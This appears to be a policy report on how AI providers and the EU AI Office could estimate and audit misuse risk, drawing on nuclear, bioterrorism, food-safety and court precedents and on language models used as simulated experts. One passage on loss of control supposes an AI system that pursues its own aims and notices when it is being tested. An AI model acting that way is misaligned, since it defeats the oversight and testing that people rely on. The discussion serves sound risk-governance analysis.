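Counting and expert judgement can work together once a model is in use. Measure 3.5 of the Code requires signatories to monitor their models after release, though Mengesha and colleagues point out that it does not specify how to analyse the data. Bayesian updating is the obvious method. It treats the experts' figure as if it came from a certain number of earlier observations and adds the new ones:

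- revised rate = (earlier events + new events) ÷ (earlier trials + new trials)

In the invented ransomware scenario, the provider could treat the experts' 2% as equivalent to having seen two of 100 attempts succeed. Suppose that in the first year after release it learns of 100 real attempts, eight of which succeed. The revised rate is (2 + 8) ÷ (100 + 100), or 5%. Expected damage rises from EUR 100 million to EUR 250 million a year, the most the provider would tolerate. A second year with the same numbers would raise the rate to 6%, and by then most of the estimate would come from real attacks.

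This works only if the provider hears about the failed attempts. If it learned of all eight successes but only 20 of the 92 failed attempts, its revised rate would be 10 ÷ 128, or 7.8%. Successes that victims kept secret would lower the figure.

For rare harms, estimates from the same method change very slowly. The next table starts from the Forecasting Research Institute panel's estimate of a 0.3% yearly chance of a major human-caused epidemic. The top row gives the panel's opinion the same weight as observing one epidemic in 333 years, and the bottom row gives it a tenth of that weight.

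| Weight of the experts' 0.3% | After 5 quiet years | After 20 quiet years | After an epidemic in the first year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 epidemic in 333 years | 0.30% | 0.28% | 0.60% |
| 0.1 epidemics in 33 years | 0.26% | 0.19% | 3.2% |

Five years without an epidemic would hardly change the estimate in either row. Halving it would take 333 such years in the top row and 33 in the bottom one. But a single epidemic would double the estimate or raise it more than tenfold, depending on how much weight the analyst gave the experts at the start. The provider should therefore record that weight before release, so that it can't later choose whichever weight gives the more convenient answer.

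A regulator who leaves the experts out still has to choose a starting assumption. Winkler and colleagues discuss a new medical dye that 167 patients had received without a serious reaction. They tried several starting assumptions that statisticians regard as neutral, and the resulting upper limit on the risk ranged from almost zero to 1.8%. When they started instead from the older dye's known rate of 0.15%, the estimate fell to 0.022%. This made good use of experience, but it depended on a judgement that the two dyes were probably similar. Experts often disagree about whether a new AI model resembles earlier ones.

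A provider can learn more about the steps that lead to a rare harm by monitoring its users. It could count how many of them try to get help with making a virus, and how often its safeguards stop them, without waiting for an epidemic. Such counts would give some support to Righetti's assumption about how many people would try, though each provider sees only its own users. The AI Office could pool the reports of serious incidents that providers must send it, but Mengesha and colleagues note that nobody has a duty to combine them or make them public.

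## How other regulators have treated expert probabilities

Regulators in other fields have used expert probabilities for decades, but they have seldom based a decision on a single overall figure. The US nuclear regulator endorsed such a figure in 1975, withdrew its endorsement in 1979, and spent years improving how it questions experts. In 2008, reviewers of a US bioterrorism risk assessment, the closest parallel to the misuse of AI, objected to experts assigning fixed probabilities to terrorists' choices. In the EU, food safety assessors elicit expert estimates under a published procedure, and the courts have ruled on how much evidence a precautionary ban needs.

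### The Reactor Safety Study

In 1972 the American government began a study of how likely a serious nuclear accident was, partly to help Congress decide whether to extend a law on the industry's liability. Records of past accidents could not provide the answer, because no commercial reactor had suffered a core melt, in which the fuel overheats and melts. Even by 1978 the largest reactors had run for only about 300 reactor-years, so by the rule of three the record showed only that the chance of a melt was below about 1% per reactor per year. The Reactor Safety Study of October 1975 estimated the chance at about 1 in 20,000, which is 200 times lower than that limit.

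The analysts reached that figure by probabilistic risk assessment. They traced the sequences of failures that could end in a core melt, looked up failure rates for parts such as valves and switches, and used engineers' judgement where data were lacking. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1979) later recounted that its own press release on the result had claimed that a person living near a plant had a one in five billion chance per year of dying in a reactor accident, and that nuclear plants were about 10,000 times less likely to cause fatal accidents than other human activities.

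Congressman Morris Udall had misgivings about the study, especially its executive summary, and the agency appointed seven reviewers, some of whom had criticized the study and some of whom had defended it. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, the reviewers (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978) could not tell whether the estimated probability of a core melt was too high or too low, but they were certain that the stated uncertainty, a factor of five, was too small.

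Their clearest example concerns control rods, which shut a reactor down. The analysts wanted the chance that three neighbouring rods would all fail. A single rod failed about once in 10,000 times, and the analysts made two models of how failures might be linked:

- If the rods fail independently, the chance is (1 in 10,000)³, or 1 in a trillion.
- If one rod failure in every hundred takes the other rods with it, the chance is 1 in a million.

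They then took the geometric mean of the two probabilities (the square root of their product), which is 1 in a billion. An ordinary average would have given 1 in 2 million, which is 500 times as high. Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of this procedure "boggles the mind", since nobody had a good reason to believe the first model at all.

Agency staff later used operating experience to estimate the chance of the whole shutdown system failing. They found one such failure in 659 reactor-years, at a German reactor where a badly cured coating had disabled the relays. They assumed that monthly tests would leave such a fault undetected for about two weeks, and calculated a failure chance of about 6 in 100,000 each time the system was needed, four to five times the study's figure.

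An AI provider could make the control-rod mistake even if its experts judged each safeguard accurately. If one technique could defeat a model's refusals, filters and account checks, multiplying the chances of getting past each would give far too low a probability that an attacker gets past all three.

Lewis and colleagues called subjective probabilities necessary and appropriate, and pointed out that the final odds at a racetrack, which are also opinions, match the results remarkably well over time. But they wanted analysts to identify every such probability and state the limits of its validity. They were reassured that the engineers had estimated the probabilities only of individual steps, mostly ones they had experience of, and had not guessed the overall chance of a core melt. They advised extra caution where there was no experience at all, as with the bursting of a reactor's pressure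 vessel.

The reviewers criticized more harshly how the agency had presented and checked the work. They struggled to follow any calculation from beginning to end. One company told the group that 34 of the 45 deficiencies it had found in the draft remained in the final version. Charts in the executive summary labelled "fatalities" showed only early deaths and left out later cancers. The summary also implied that the risk was acceptable, a judgment the group considered separate from estimating the risk.

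One of the seven, the physicist Frank von Hippel, went further in a footnote. He doubted that anyone could use the method to show with high confidence that the chance of a core melt was well below the limit set by experience. The same doubt applies to very low estimates of the chance of an engineered epidemic.

### What the nuclear regulator kept

On 18 January 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary and said it no longer considered the study's estimate of overall risk reliable. It told its staff to send the review with every new copy of the study and to check whether earlier licensing decisions had relied on the figures.

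The agency did not give up the method, however. The same statement supported wider use of probabilistic risk assessment, and the instructions to staff separated what they could do with it from what they could not:

| Use of the study's figures | Instruction to staff in 1979 |
|---|---|
| Principal basis for a regulatory decision | Not allowed |
| Comparing alternative designs or requirements | Allowed, if staff considered the reviewers' criticisms |
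| Ranking accident sequences by importance | Allowed where the cases were similar enough to compare |
| Absolute failure rates for parts of a plant | Only with adequate data, and with either a measure of the uncertainty or a cautious analysis |
| Comparing nuclear power with other risks | Only with the wide range of uncertainty stated |

Ten weeks later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania suffered a partial core melt. If the chance of a melt was 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, the chance of at least one melt in 659 reactor-years was about 3%. A single accident can't prove that the estimate was too low, but it gave people good reason to doubt it.

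The study's ranking of accidents held up much better. Lewis and colleagues complained in 1978 that the agency was neglecting three contributors to risk that the study had identified as important: small leaks of cooling water, human errors, and transients, which are disturbances to normal running. The Three Mile Island accident involved all three. A disturbance opened a relief valve, which stuck open and let cooling water escape, and the operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling. An agency that had ignored the overall figure and acted on the ranking would have focused on the kinds of failure that occurred there.

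This is good evidence that estimates can help people choose between safeguards even when the totals are unreliable. That use depends on the ranking staying the same after people act on it, as it does for valves. Criminals can change their plans in response to safeguards, which can change the ranking.

### How the nuclear industry improved its panels

The agency's next large study, NUREG-1150, covered five American plants. Reviewers of the 1987 draft criticised its method of collecting expert judgements, so the team started again with a more formal process. It recruited specialists from outside the project, trained them to state probabilities, gave them written descriptions of each question and let them share evidence at meetings. An interviewer then questioned each expert separately, and the analysts averaged the answers with equal weights. The final version came out in 1990.

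The team used this treatment only for important, poorly understood questions, such as whether the containment building would survive if molten fuel burst out of the reactor vessel. The experts could draw on physical theory, computer models and small-scale experiments. The analysts stated the large uncertainty as ranges and carried it through to the results.

In the 1980s, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and the Electric Power Research Institute, an industry body, each used experts to estimate how often strong earthquake shaking would hit nuclear plants in the eastern United States. Their average estimates for the same sites differed greatly, and were especially sensitive to how each team treated experts with extreme views. In 1997 the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC), chaired by Robert Budnitz, one of the seven reviewers in 1978, concluded that the main pitfalls in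 such studies were procedural rather than technical.

SSHAC set out four levels of study, from a small team that reviews the literature to a panel of experts who debate in workshops under a facilitator. Experts have to evaluate all the credible models, including those of their rivals, instead of defending their own. The aim is to represent the centre and spread of what informed specialists would believe. Reviewers follow the work as it proceeds. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission told plant operators to reassess their earthquake hazards, and operators in the western states used level 3 SSHAC studies.

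SaferAI's ransomware panel had the same trouble with extreme views. SSHAC would require the people behind those estimates to justify them against the alternatives in front of their colleagues. That takes far longer than a two-hour workshop, and a study at the higher levels can take years. Earthquake faults change slowly enough for the result to remain useful, but an AI provider that spent three years on an estimate would have replaced the model long before finishing.

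### Probabilities as one part of a decision

The nuclear agency also had to decide how much weight such figures should carry. Its answer since 1998 has been Regulatory Guide 1.174, which covers operators who want to change something that their licence requires. The agency calls this approach "risk-informed", to distinguish it from a "risk-based" one in which the calculated figure would decide alone. Under the guide, a change has to pass five tests:

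- It meets the existing regulations, unless the operator has asked for an exemption.
- It keeps defence in depth, meaning several independent barriers against an accident.
- It keeps sufficient safety margins.
- Any increase in risk is small.
- The operator monitors the effects afterwards.

Only the fourth of these needs a probability. Suppose an operator wants to keep a backup generator out of service for 14 days at a time instead of 3, and calculates that this would raise the chance of core damage by 1 in 2 million per year. The guide treats an increase below 1 in a million as very small, so the change would normally meet the risk requirement. An increase between 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000 would meet it only if the plant's total chance of core damage was below 1 in 10,000 per year, and the agency would not normally consider anything larger. But even with an increase of 1 in 2 million,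 the operator would fail if the plant had no second source of power during the 14 days.

The Code of Practice similarly uses capability tiers and a safety margin alongside the risk estimate. People who want estimates to inform decisions but not determine them can fairly cite the nuclear agency as a precedent.

The precedent is less helpful to providers who argue that their model adds only a small amount of risk. A middle-sized increase at a reactor is acceptable only if the total risk is known to be low, and the agency expects operators to track how successive changes add up. A provider that compares its model only with a competitor's would leave out the total. In the ransomware scenario, ten models that each added EUR 10 million of damage a year would together double the original EUR 100 million, though none of them looked important alone.

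The inputs to a risk estimate also matter. Most failure rates for pumps and valves come from decades of operating records, and experts fill the gaps. In a risk model for a new AI system, the most important inputs are expert judgements.

### When the hazard can change its mind

The Reactor Safety Study left out sabotage, and Lewis and colleagues agreed with this because nobody could estimate the probability of sabotage with any confidence. The study had instead cited analyses concluding that a plant's protections against accidents also made sabotage harder, and that the worst sabotage should do no more harm than the worst accident. There is no similar limit on the harm from misuse of AI.

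A 2004 presidential directive required the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to assess biological threats every two years. The department finished the first assessment in January 2006, according to the National Academies, which advise the American government on science. Battelle, a research contractor, built the model, which covered 27 natural disease agents and a strain of anthrax engineered to resist drugs. Dozens of specialists in biological weapons estimated the probability of each step in an attack, such as terrorists choosing a certain target, choosing a certain agent, and acquiring it. The analysts multiplied these probabilities and combined the result with simulated deaths and other losses.

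At the department's request, the National Research Council, the Academies' research arm, appointed a committee to review the work. Five of its members summarised their objections in a commentary, *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008). They wrote that the experts had treated terrorists' decisions like earthquakes or reactor failures. Terrorists study their opponents' weak points and choose accordingly. The five argued that, had the same method been applied before the 11 September 2001 attacks, experts would have given small probabilities to Al-Qaeda choosing the World Trade Center and to its choosing planes, and multiplying them would have made the threat look insignificant.

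That example is a little unfair to the method, because an analyst who adds up all the plausible plots can get a large total even if the chance of any one plot is small. The objection is much stronger when somebody uses the figures to choose a defence. Suppose criminals in the invented ransomware scenario make 100 attempts a year, 60 on hospitals and 40 on schools. Each attempt has a 2% chance of success, and each success would cause EUR 50 million of damage. The hospitals then improve their defences, which halves the chance of a successful attack on them to 1%.

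| How criminals respond | Successes a year | Damage a year |
|---|---|---|
| They keep the same targets | 1.4 | EUR 70 million |
| Half of those attacking hospitals switch to schools | 1.7 | EUR 85 million |
| All of those attacking hospitals switch to schools | 2.0 | EUR 100 million |

A calculation with fixed probabilities gives only the first row, where the new defences save EUR 30 million, but the true saving could be zero. A provider would make the same error if it assumed that criminals blocked by its filters would give up, when some would move to another company's model.

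This explains why the committee objected to a use of the figures that the nuclear agency had allowed. The department reported relative results, which the National Academies say its analysts calculated by dividing each agent's risk by the total. Officials could then see which agents deserved the most money for research and vaccines. But a vaccine against the top-ranked agent changes the ranking, because it makes that agent less attractive to terrorists and others more so.

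Parnell and colleagues also objected that the department's disease models needed values that could not be obtained from clinical data, even for anthrax, and so seemed more precise than they were. They added that officials could not easily use the tool to test different defences. The committee unanimously concluded that the assessment was inadequate and should not be the basis for later ones.

It proposed having analysts work out what terrorists would do, rather than asking experts for the probability. The five members describe three ways to do this: modelling both sides' decisions in a decision tree, planning defences on the assumption that attackers see them and respond, or using game theory. All three start from the attacker's aims and calculate the best plan for achieving them. The National Academies also discuss exercises in which a "red team" plays the terrorists and tries to win.

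### The department's reply

Before the committee published its report, DHS (2008) reviewed a draft and called its central recommendation a philosophical assertion that many specialists did not share. Two outside risk analysts had polled leading colleagues for the department and reported that eliciting probabilities for terrorists' decisions was at best reasonable and at worst open to scientific debate. The department also ran a simpler analysis in parallel, which it said confirmed 75% to 80% of the priorities.

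DHS's best argument was that its probabilities already allowed for an intelligent opponent, because the intelligence analysts who supplied them had first discussed the terrorists' aims and knowledge. According to DHS, one member of the committee had accepted at a meeting that this was possible. The department also criticized the proposed models for assuming that terrorists know which plan would do the most damage, when the American government, with far better models than terrorists have, could not always predict that.

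Both sides have a point, and they are partly answering different questions. An expert who knows a group well can give a sensible probability for what it will do next year if nothing else changes. That probability is little help in predicting how the group will respond to a new defence, which an official would need to ask about separately. Calculating the attacker's best plan accounts for the response but overstates the attacker's skill. In the ransomware table, this calculation would give the bottom row, but the truth may well lie in the middle one.

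The department said on its website that it would take up all ["credible, substantiated and actionable"]() recommendations in later assessments, and it had already planned work on decision models.

### How far the criticism reaches AI

The committee's members did not reject probabilistic risk assessment for hazards that don't involve an adversary. In *Intelligent Adversary Risk Analysis*, Parnell, Smith and Moxley (2009) accept that it has worked for natural and engineering hazards, but object to using it for opponents who can observe a country's weaknesses.

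Most estimates of AI misuse depend on both technical questions and attackers' choices. Murray and colleagues cite the nuclear industry's use of expert panels as a precedent for their own, which is reasonable for some of their inputs. Whether a criminal with a certain model could write working malware is mainly a technical question that researchers can test in trials. But how many gangs will enter the trade and how often each will attack are choices, and SaferAI's experts estimated those figures in much the same way as the department's experts estimated theirs.

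Studying costs is one way to narrow the gap, because attackers respond to them. Murray and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Rodriguez and others that drew on more than 12,000 real cases of AI use in cyberattacks. It identified the steps that take up at least a tenth of an attack's resources and measured how much AI reduces their cost. An analyst could use such results to assess which attacks would become worthwhile, but would still have to judge how criminals weigh the money against the risk of prison. SaferAI's own method focuses less on cost and more on the likelihood of each step.

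Loss of control raises the same difficulty. If an AI system pursued its own aims and could notice when people were testing it, assigning fixed probabilities to its behaviour would be as doubtful as assigning them to a terrorist's.

### Expert panels in EU food safety

EFSA, the EU's food safety authority, deals mostly with hazards that do not act strategically, such as bacteria, residues and plant pests. Its 2014 guidance on expert elicitation has one group define the question, another choose the experts and the method, and a third run the sessions. The methods include Cooke's, which weights experts by their performance on test questions, and Delphi, which uses anonymous rounds. In the Sheffield method, experts meet and agree on the probability distribution that an impartial observer would reach after hearing them all. The organisers document each stage so that readers can see how they got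 from the question to the final figure.

The European Commission has used expert estimates from EFSA directly in making EU law. EFSA's specialists estimated how much of a harvest each candidate plant pest would destroy, how fast it would spread, and how long it would go undetected. The Commission combined these estimates with economic data to decide which pests needed the strictest surveillance, and listed 20 priority pests in 2019. It used the estimates to rank pests, not to judge whether some level of damage was acceptable. Unlike terrorists, pests cannot respond to a ranking by shifting to neglected targets, so this ranking avoids a weakness of the bioterrorism one.

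EFSA's assessors work for a public body and gain nothing from a low estimate. EFSA's guidance gives AI providers a good procedure to copy, but copying it would not make them as independent.

### How much evidence a precautionary ban needs

The EU's precautionary principle allows authorities to act before scientists have settled whether a danger is real. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, note that the principle played a key role in early EU risk regulation and that applying it still requires a risk assessment. The leading cases are *Pfizer* and *Alpharma*, both decided on 11 September 2002 by the court now called the General Court.

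Farmers used to add small doses of antibiotics to animal feed to speed up growth. In 1998 the Council of the EU banned four of these antibiotics from feed because it feared that resistant bacteria would pass from animals to people and make medicines useless. Pfizer made one of the four, virginiamycin, and Alpharma sold another, bacitracin zinc. Both companies argued that nobody had shown a real risk. The EU's own scientific committee on animal nutrition had concluded that virginiamycin posed no immediate danger to public health in Denmark, the country that had asked for a ban.

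The court upheld the ban in both cases. It held that an authority may not act on a purely hypothetical risk, meaning scientifically unverified conjecture, but doesn't have to wait for conclusive proof. The risk must be adequately backed by the scientific data available at the time. The court regarded risk as a matter of probability, yet it didn't ask the Council for a numerical probability. It separated the scientific assessment from the political decision on how much risk society should accept, and left that decision to public authorities.

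Expert advice had to meet standards of excellence, transparency and independence. The Council could depart from its committee's opinion only if it gave scientific reasons of at least equal quality. In *Alpharma*, the Council had not obtained an opinion on bacitracin zinc. The court accepted this but said that authorities could act without one only in exceptional circumstances and with other adequate guarantees of scientific objectivity.

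This probably means the AI Office could restrict a model without stating a probability of harm, so long as it had solid evidence, such as test results and incidents, that the danger was more than speculation. A panel's estimate of 5% would add little if the experts had no basis for it, because it would still be conjecture. This need for evidence partly answers Narayanan and Kapoor's demand that officials give reasons for a restriction, though the court required less than they would, since it accepted a ban that scientists still disputed.

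The judgments are much less informative about a provider that relies on a low estimate to release a model, because Pfizer and Alpharma were challenging a restriction. No court has ruled on an elicited probability under the AI Act. The reasoning does fit the Code's recital on precaution, in that limited evidence can justify protecting the public, and neither company won by pointing out how much was still unknown.

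### The conditions for acceptance

Expert figures gained acceptance in these cases under fairly consistent conditions, and AI meets some of them better than others.

| Condition | Where it applied | Whether AI meets it |
|---|---|---|
| Published procedure | SSHAC's four levels; EFSA's guidance | Partly: researchers have published methods, but the Code does not name one |
| Independent review | The 1978 review; SSHAC's reviewers | Rarely: the rules on outside evaluators concern tests of models, not expert panels |
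| Known physical system | Reactors, earthquakes, plant pests | Only for technical steps, not for what attackers choose to do |
| Other safeguards, whatever the figure | Regulatory Guide 1.174 | Yes on paper, through the Code's capability tiers |

The lack of a published procedure is the easiest gap to close. SaferAI has described its steps in enough detail for others to repeat them, and the AI Office could adopt an existing protocol from EFSA, but so far it has not. Gasiola and colleagues found no specific method for calculating risk in any of the European Commission's documents on the AI Act, from the first impact assessment to recent guidelines.

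Independent review takes longer, but the nuclear case suggests it is worth the time. The agency had praised its 1975 study as realistic and had received more than 1,800 pages of comments on it. Yet the serious errors in the figures were officially recognized only after seven outsiders with access to the staff had spent a year examining them.

No procedure can make criminals as predictable as a well-understood physical system. Providers can reduce this problem by asking experts about technical steps separately from attackers' choices, and by asking how those choices would change after each safeguard. They would then at least know which part of the estimate has a precedent in nuclear engineering and which part resembles the bioterrorism assessment.

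The Code's capability tiers serve some of the same purpose as defence in depth in a reactor. Engineers can calculate and test the strength of a containment building, but a model's refusals and filters have to hold against people who look for ways round them. How far those safeguards can make up for a poor risk estimate therefore depends on the same attackers whose behaviour made the estimate poor.

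## Whether a regulator can check a figure that the provider produced

A regulator can check most of the steps a provider took to reach its figure, but it can seldom check whether the figure is right. This matters because, under the Code, the provider chooses the scenarios, experts, method and acceptance criteria, and a low estimate helps it release its product.

### How the same facts give different figures

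Gasiola and colleagues warn of "risk hacking", in which a company picks whichever reading of the Act's terms gives it the lowest risk. The company can do this without lying because "probability" is ambiguous. A forecast of a 40% chance of rain can mean that it rained on 40% of similar past days, or that it will rain for about 40% of today, in which case rain at some point is almost certain.

The invented ransomware scenario involves similar choices. In it, criminals make 100 attempts a year and 2% succeed. Suppose they use the model for every attempt, and the model handles a billion conversations a year.

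| Event that the provider reports | Probability |
|---|---|
| One conversation leads to a successful attack | 1 in 500 million |
| One attempt succeeds | 2% |
| At least one attempt succeeds in a month | About 15% |
| At least one attempt succeeds in a year | About 87% |

All four rows describe the same two successful attacks and EUR 100 million of damage a year. But a provider that rates probability and impact in words, as the Code allows, could use the first row to call a successful attack "extremely unlikely". Reporting the expected damage per year would prevent this, because the total doesn't depend on which event the provider starts from.

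The figure also depends on the time span it covers. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel put the yearly chance of a major epidemic at 1.5% if models matched top virologists, which is about 0.75% over six months and 14% over ten years. A provider that replaced its model twice a year could correctly report 0.75% for each model, while over ten years the public faced the combined risk from all twenty.

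Gasiola and colleagues point out that an analyst who relies only on counts will estimate zero for any harm missing from the data, which rewards companies for collecting little. A regulator could reverse that incentive by asking for the upper limit from the rule of three. A provider that checked 100 conversations and found no harm would have to report a risk of up to 3%, while one that checked 10,000 and found none could report up to 0.03%.

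Finally, the figure depends on how the experts' answers are summarised. If eight experts estimate a 2% success rate and two estimate 20%, the median is 2% and the mean is 5.6%. Expected damage is EUR 100 million a year with the median and EUR 280 million with the mean, and neither calculation contains an error.

Gasiola and colleagues think no single interpretation of probability suits every case, so they recommend requiring estimates under several. This would add little cost, since the main expense is asking the experts, and a computer can summarise their answers in many ways. The AI Office would still have to decide which figure to compare with a limit.

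### Why severity might come first

The Act does not specify how to combine probability and severity. The obvious method is to multiply them, which can make rare catastrophes look minor. A EUR 100 billion disaster with a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening each year has an expected cost of EUR 10 million a year, a tenth of the ransomware figure.

Gasiola and colleagues favour a "severity-first" approach, in which the regulator first judges how bad a harm would be and considers probability only for harms above a certain severity. A regulator who screened by probability first could dismiss the EUR 100 billion disaster before considering its size. Starting with severity also saves effort, because probabilities are often hard to estimate.

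They find this approach in the Act, which bans some uses, such as most live facial recognition by police in public places, regardless of how likely harm is. They would also weigh the harm against the system's purpose and the costs of regulation.

Their argument mainly concerns AI systems with a particular use, such as screening job applicants, which the Act sorts into risk levels. A company can avoid the high-risk rules for some listed uses if it judges that its system poses no significant risk. A low estimate cannot free a general-purpose model from its duties in the same way, because the rules on systemic risk apply mainly on the basis of the model's capabilities. A low estimate does help the provider argue that the risk is acceptable, so there is a similar temptation to estimate low, but the Code's capability tiers limit how much this helps the provider.

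The severity-first idea applies fairly well to general-purpose AI. The Code already requires every signatory to assess four kinds of serious harm, however unlikely the provider thinks they are. Weighing harm against a system's purpose applies less well, because a general-purpose model has no single purpose.

Putting severity first does not make the probability easier to check, though, and providers can also understate severity. The figure of EUR 50 million per ransomware attack includes financial losses but not the deaths of patients whose treatment a hospital has to delay. An EU court did order the Commission to pay EUR 400 to a person whose data it had unlawfully transferred, but damage to democracy has no obvious monetary value. For harms like that, Gasiola and colleagues suggest ranking severity on a coarse scale.

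### Two panels and opposite decisions

Suppose the provider in the ransomware scenario may accept at most EUR 20 million of expected damage a year. Panel A gives the familiar estimate of EUR 100 million. Panel B thinks that there are 10 criminal groups instead of 20 and that 0.2% of attempts succeed instead of 2%:

- 10 groups × 5 attempts a year each = 50 attempts a year
- 50 attempts × 0.2% chance of success = 0.1 successes a year
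- 0.1 successes × EUR 50 million = EUR 5 million a year

Panel B's figures would allow the provider to release the model, but Panel A's would not. A reviewer who sees only the totals can't tell which panel is closer to the truth. The reviewer can learn more from the inputs, especially if each panel splits the chance of success into the same three steps.

| Input | Panel A | Panel B | Panel A's total if only this input changes |
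|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 20 | 10 | EUR 50 million |
| Chance of getting into the network | 20% | 10% | EUR 50 million |
| Chance of gaining control once inside | 50% | 20% | EUR 40 million |
| Chance of locking enough data | 20% | 10% | EUR 50 million |

The panels' totals differ twentyfold, although their values for any one input differ by at most a factor of 2.5. No single change brings Panel A's total below the limit. A provider that wanted a low figure could therefore get one by adjusting every input slightly in that direction, and none of its choices would look absurd.

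The reviewer should first check that the panels answered the same question. *Quantitative AI risk assessment* notes that experts often interpret even very narrow questions differently. If Panel B's experts counted every automated scan of a company's website as an attempt, 0.2% may be a sensible success rate, but five attempts per group would then be far too few. With 50 attempts per group, Panel B's total would be EUR 50 million, well over the limit.

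If the definitions match, the chance of success deserves attention before the number of groups, because using Panel B's 0.2% in Panel A's calculation lowers the total to EUR 10 million, while using Panel B's 10 groups lowers it only to EUR 50 million. Of the three steps, gaining control is the best one to check first, because the panels disagree most about it and testers can measure it. Thirty exercises in which testers start inside a realistic company network should be enough to distinguish a 50% chance of gaining control from a 20% chance fairly reliably.

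If the exercises support Panel A's 50%, Panel B's total rises to EUR 12.5 million, which is still acceptable. But if Panel A is also right about any one of the other three inputs, the total reaches EUR 25 million, which exceeds the limit. The reviewer can now ask the provider to defend all three, instead of arguing about whether the risk is "low".

*Quantitative AI risk assessment* argues that putting numbers on nuclear risk made safety claims easier to audit. For AI, a regulator can audit the provider's figure only if the provider discloses the inputs as well as the total.

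Averaging the two panels' totals also requires judgement. The ordinary average is EUR 52.5 million, and the geometric mean is about EUR 22 million. Both exceed the limit here, but if the limit were EUR 30 million, the choice of average would decide whether the provider could release the model.

The provider may also have commissioned several panels and reported only one. If three panels give independent estimates, each equally likely to be above or below the limit, there is an 87.5% chance that at least one estimate is below it. A reviewer could examine the reported panel's work in detail and find nothing wrong with it.

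### Language models as stand-ins for experts

A provider can run far more panels if the experts are language models. SaferAI used language models because few people understand both AI and a particular area of risk, and because its nine cyber scenarios needed thousands of estimates. The September 2026 workshop report *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* gives similar reasons for considering them to replace or supplement human experts, and recommends a structured process like the one used with people.

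In SaferAI's cyber study, Murray and colleagues prompted Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as each of five invented professionals. On the one ransomware scenario that human experts also estimated, the model's probabilities were within 6% of the experts' on average and never more than 15% away. Its estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were often lower than the experts', by as much as 70%.

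The low quantities matter because the calculation multiplies them. If stand-ins judged the chance of success as the human experts did, but understated the number of groups and the attempts per group by 70% each, Panel A's estimate would fall from EUR 100 million to EUR 9 million, below the EUR 20 million limit.

The model also sometimes estimated less extra risk from an AI that could solve a harder task than from one that could solve only an easier task, even though its instructions specified that the more capable AI could do everything the other could. Murray and colleagues suggest that these estimates may have reflected how relevant each task seemed, or that the model may have assessed difficulty more accurately than they did in their ranking.

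Lorenz and Fritz (2026) ran a broader test in *Scalable Delphi*. Fritz also co-authored SaferAI's cyber study, so the test was not fully independent. They gave panels of simulated experts the malware question that two groups of human experts had answered in SaferAI's earlier pilot. Panels running on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 differed from one human group by an average of 5 percentage points. The two human groups differed from each other by 16.6 points, so the GPT-5.1 panels must have differed from the other group by at least 11.6. Panels running on Claude Opus 4.1 differed from the closer group by 12.8 points.

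A language model standing in for experts can't agree with two groups of experts that disagree, so agreement with experts is a loose test. Agreement doesn't establish accuracy either, because two methods can agree and both be wrong, as Murray and colleagues concede. Language models could also share the experts' mistakes, because they learn from much the same reports and articles.

Lorenz and Fritz also tested accuracy using questions with known answers. They gave the panels most of the published scores on three hacking benchmarks and asked them to predict the rest. Panels running on GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 were off by about 4.5 to 6 points on average, compared with 12 to 20 points for a simple average of the scores they were given. When the researchers hid the names of the AI agents and benchmarks, the predictions on two of the benchmarks became useless. Much of the accuracy therefore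 depended on recognising familiar systems, which might not help with a new model. On one benchmark, the largest error was for an agent better than any the panel had seen, and providers often have to make predictions about such systems before a release.

These tests concern how well AI agents solve puzzles, not how often criminals succeed, and Lorenz and Fritz acknowledge that they can't prove the risk estimates right. The simulated experts were also overconfident, as their ranges contained the true score in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark.

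A panel of five simulated experts also varies less than its size suggests. In the ransomware study, different profiles on the same model initially gave probabilities 2.4 points apart on average, and only 0.5 points apart after the feedback round. The same profile on different models gave answers 4.8 points apart, and feedback barely reduced this. A provider could therefore influence the result more by choosing the model than by choosing the profiles. Claude Opus 4.1 predicted larger increases in the number of attackers and attempts as AI becomes more capable than GPT-5.1 did, so a provider that wanted a low total could choose GPT-5.1.

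Simulated experts may be more useful to the reviewer than to the provider. According to Lorenz and Fritz, a three-round study with human experts typically takes three to four months, while simulated panels can repeat an exercise cheaply whenever the evidence or the wording changes. In the ransomware study, the simulated experts gave surprisingly low figures for the ransom. The instructions listed a 30% chance that a victim pays and an average payment of $550,000, and most of the simulated experts started from their product, $165,000, although the question concerned only victims who pay. After the researchers clarified the wording, GPT-5.1's answers came within 6% of the human median at every level of capability.

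The AI Office could use the same technique on a provider's instructions, running them on several models and removing one piece of evidence at a time to see which answers change. This would reveal ambiguous questions and estimates that rest on a single source, without treating the simulated experts' figures as evidence of the true risk.

### What the AI Office could ask for

The table compares what a reviewer would need in order to check an expert panel with what a signatory's Model Report must contain.

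| Request | What it could reveal in the ransomware example | Whether a Model Report must include it |
|---|---|---|
| How the provider chose its experts, and who declined | Most of the panel works for the provider | No |
| Each expert's answers before and after discussion | Two experts said 20%, although the median was 2% | No |
| Each expert's reasons | Some experts counted automated scans as attempts | Partly: the reasons for the overall estimate |
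| A test of how the total changes with each input | The total passes only if three inputs are all low | Partly: the conditions under which the justification would fail |
| A second panel's estimate | The totals are EUR 5 million and EUR 100 million | No |

The choice of experts matters even when nobody is trying to influence the result. SaferAI calls the nine experts in its cyber study a convenience sample, and nobody knows whether the 34 others it invited would have answered differently. Experts may not want their names published next to their figures, but a provider could replace the names with codes and still give the AI Office each expert's employer, field and any payments.

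The AI Office probably already has the power to obtain most of this, since the Commission can demand documents from providers. One stated objective of the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) is to enable the AI Office to assess whether signatories comply. But a provider can't hand over experts' individual answers if it never kept them, so the AI Office would need to announce in advance which records it expects. It could also ask providers to register each panel before the experts answer, along with the questions, the limit and the rule for combining the answers. A provider that commissioned three panels and reported only the lowest figure would then be breaking a rule.

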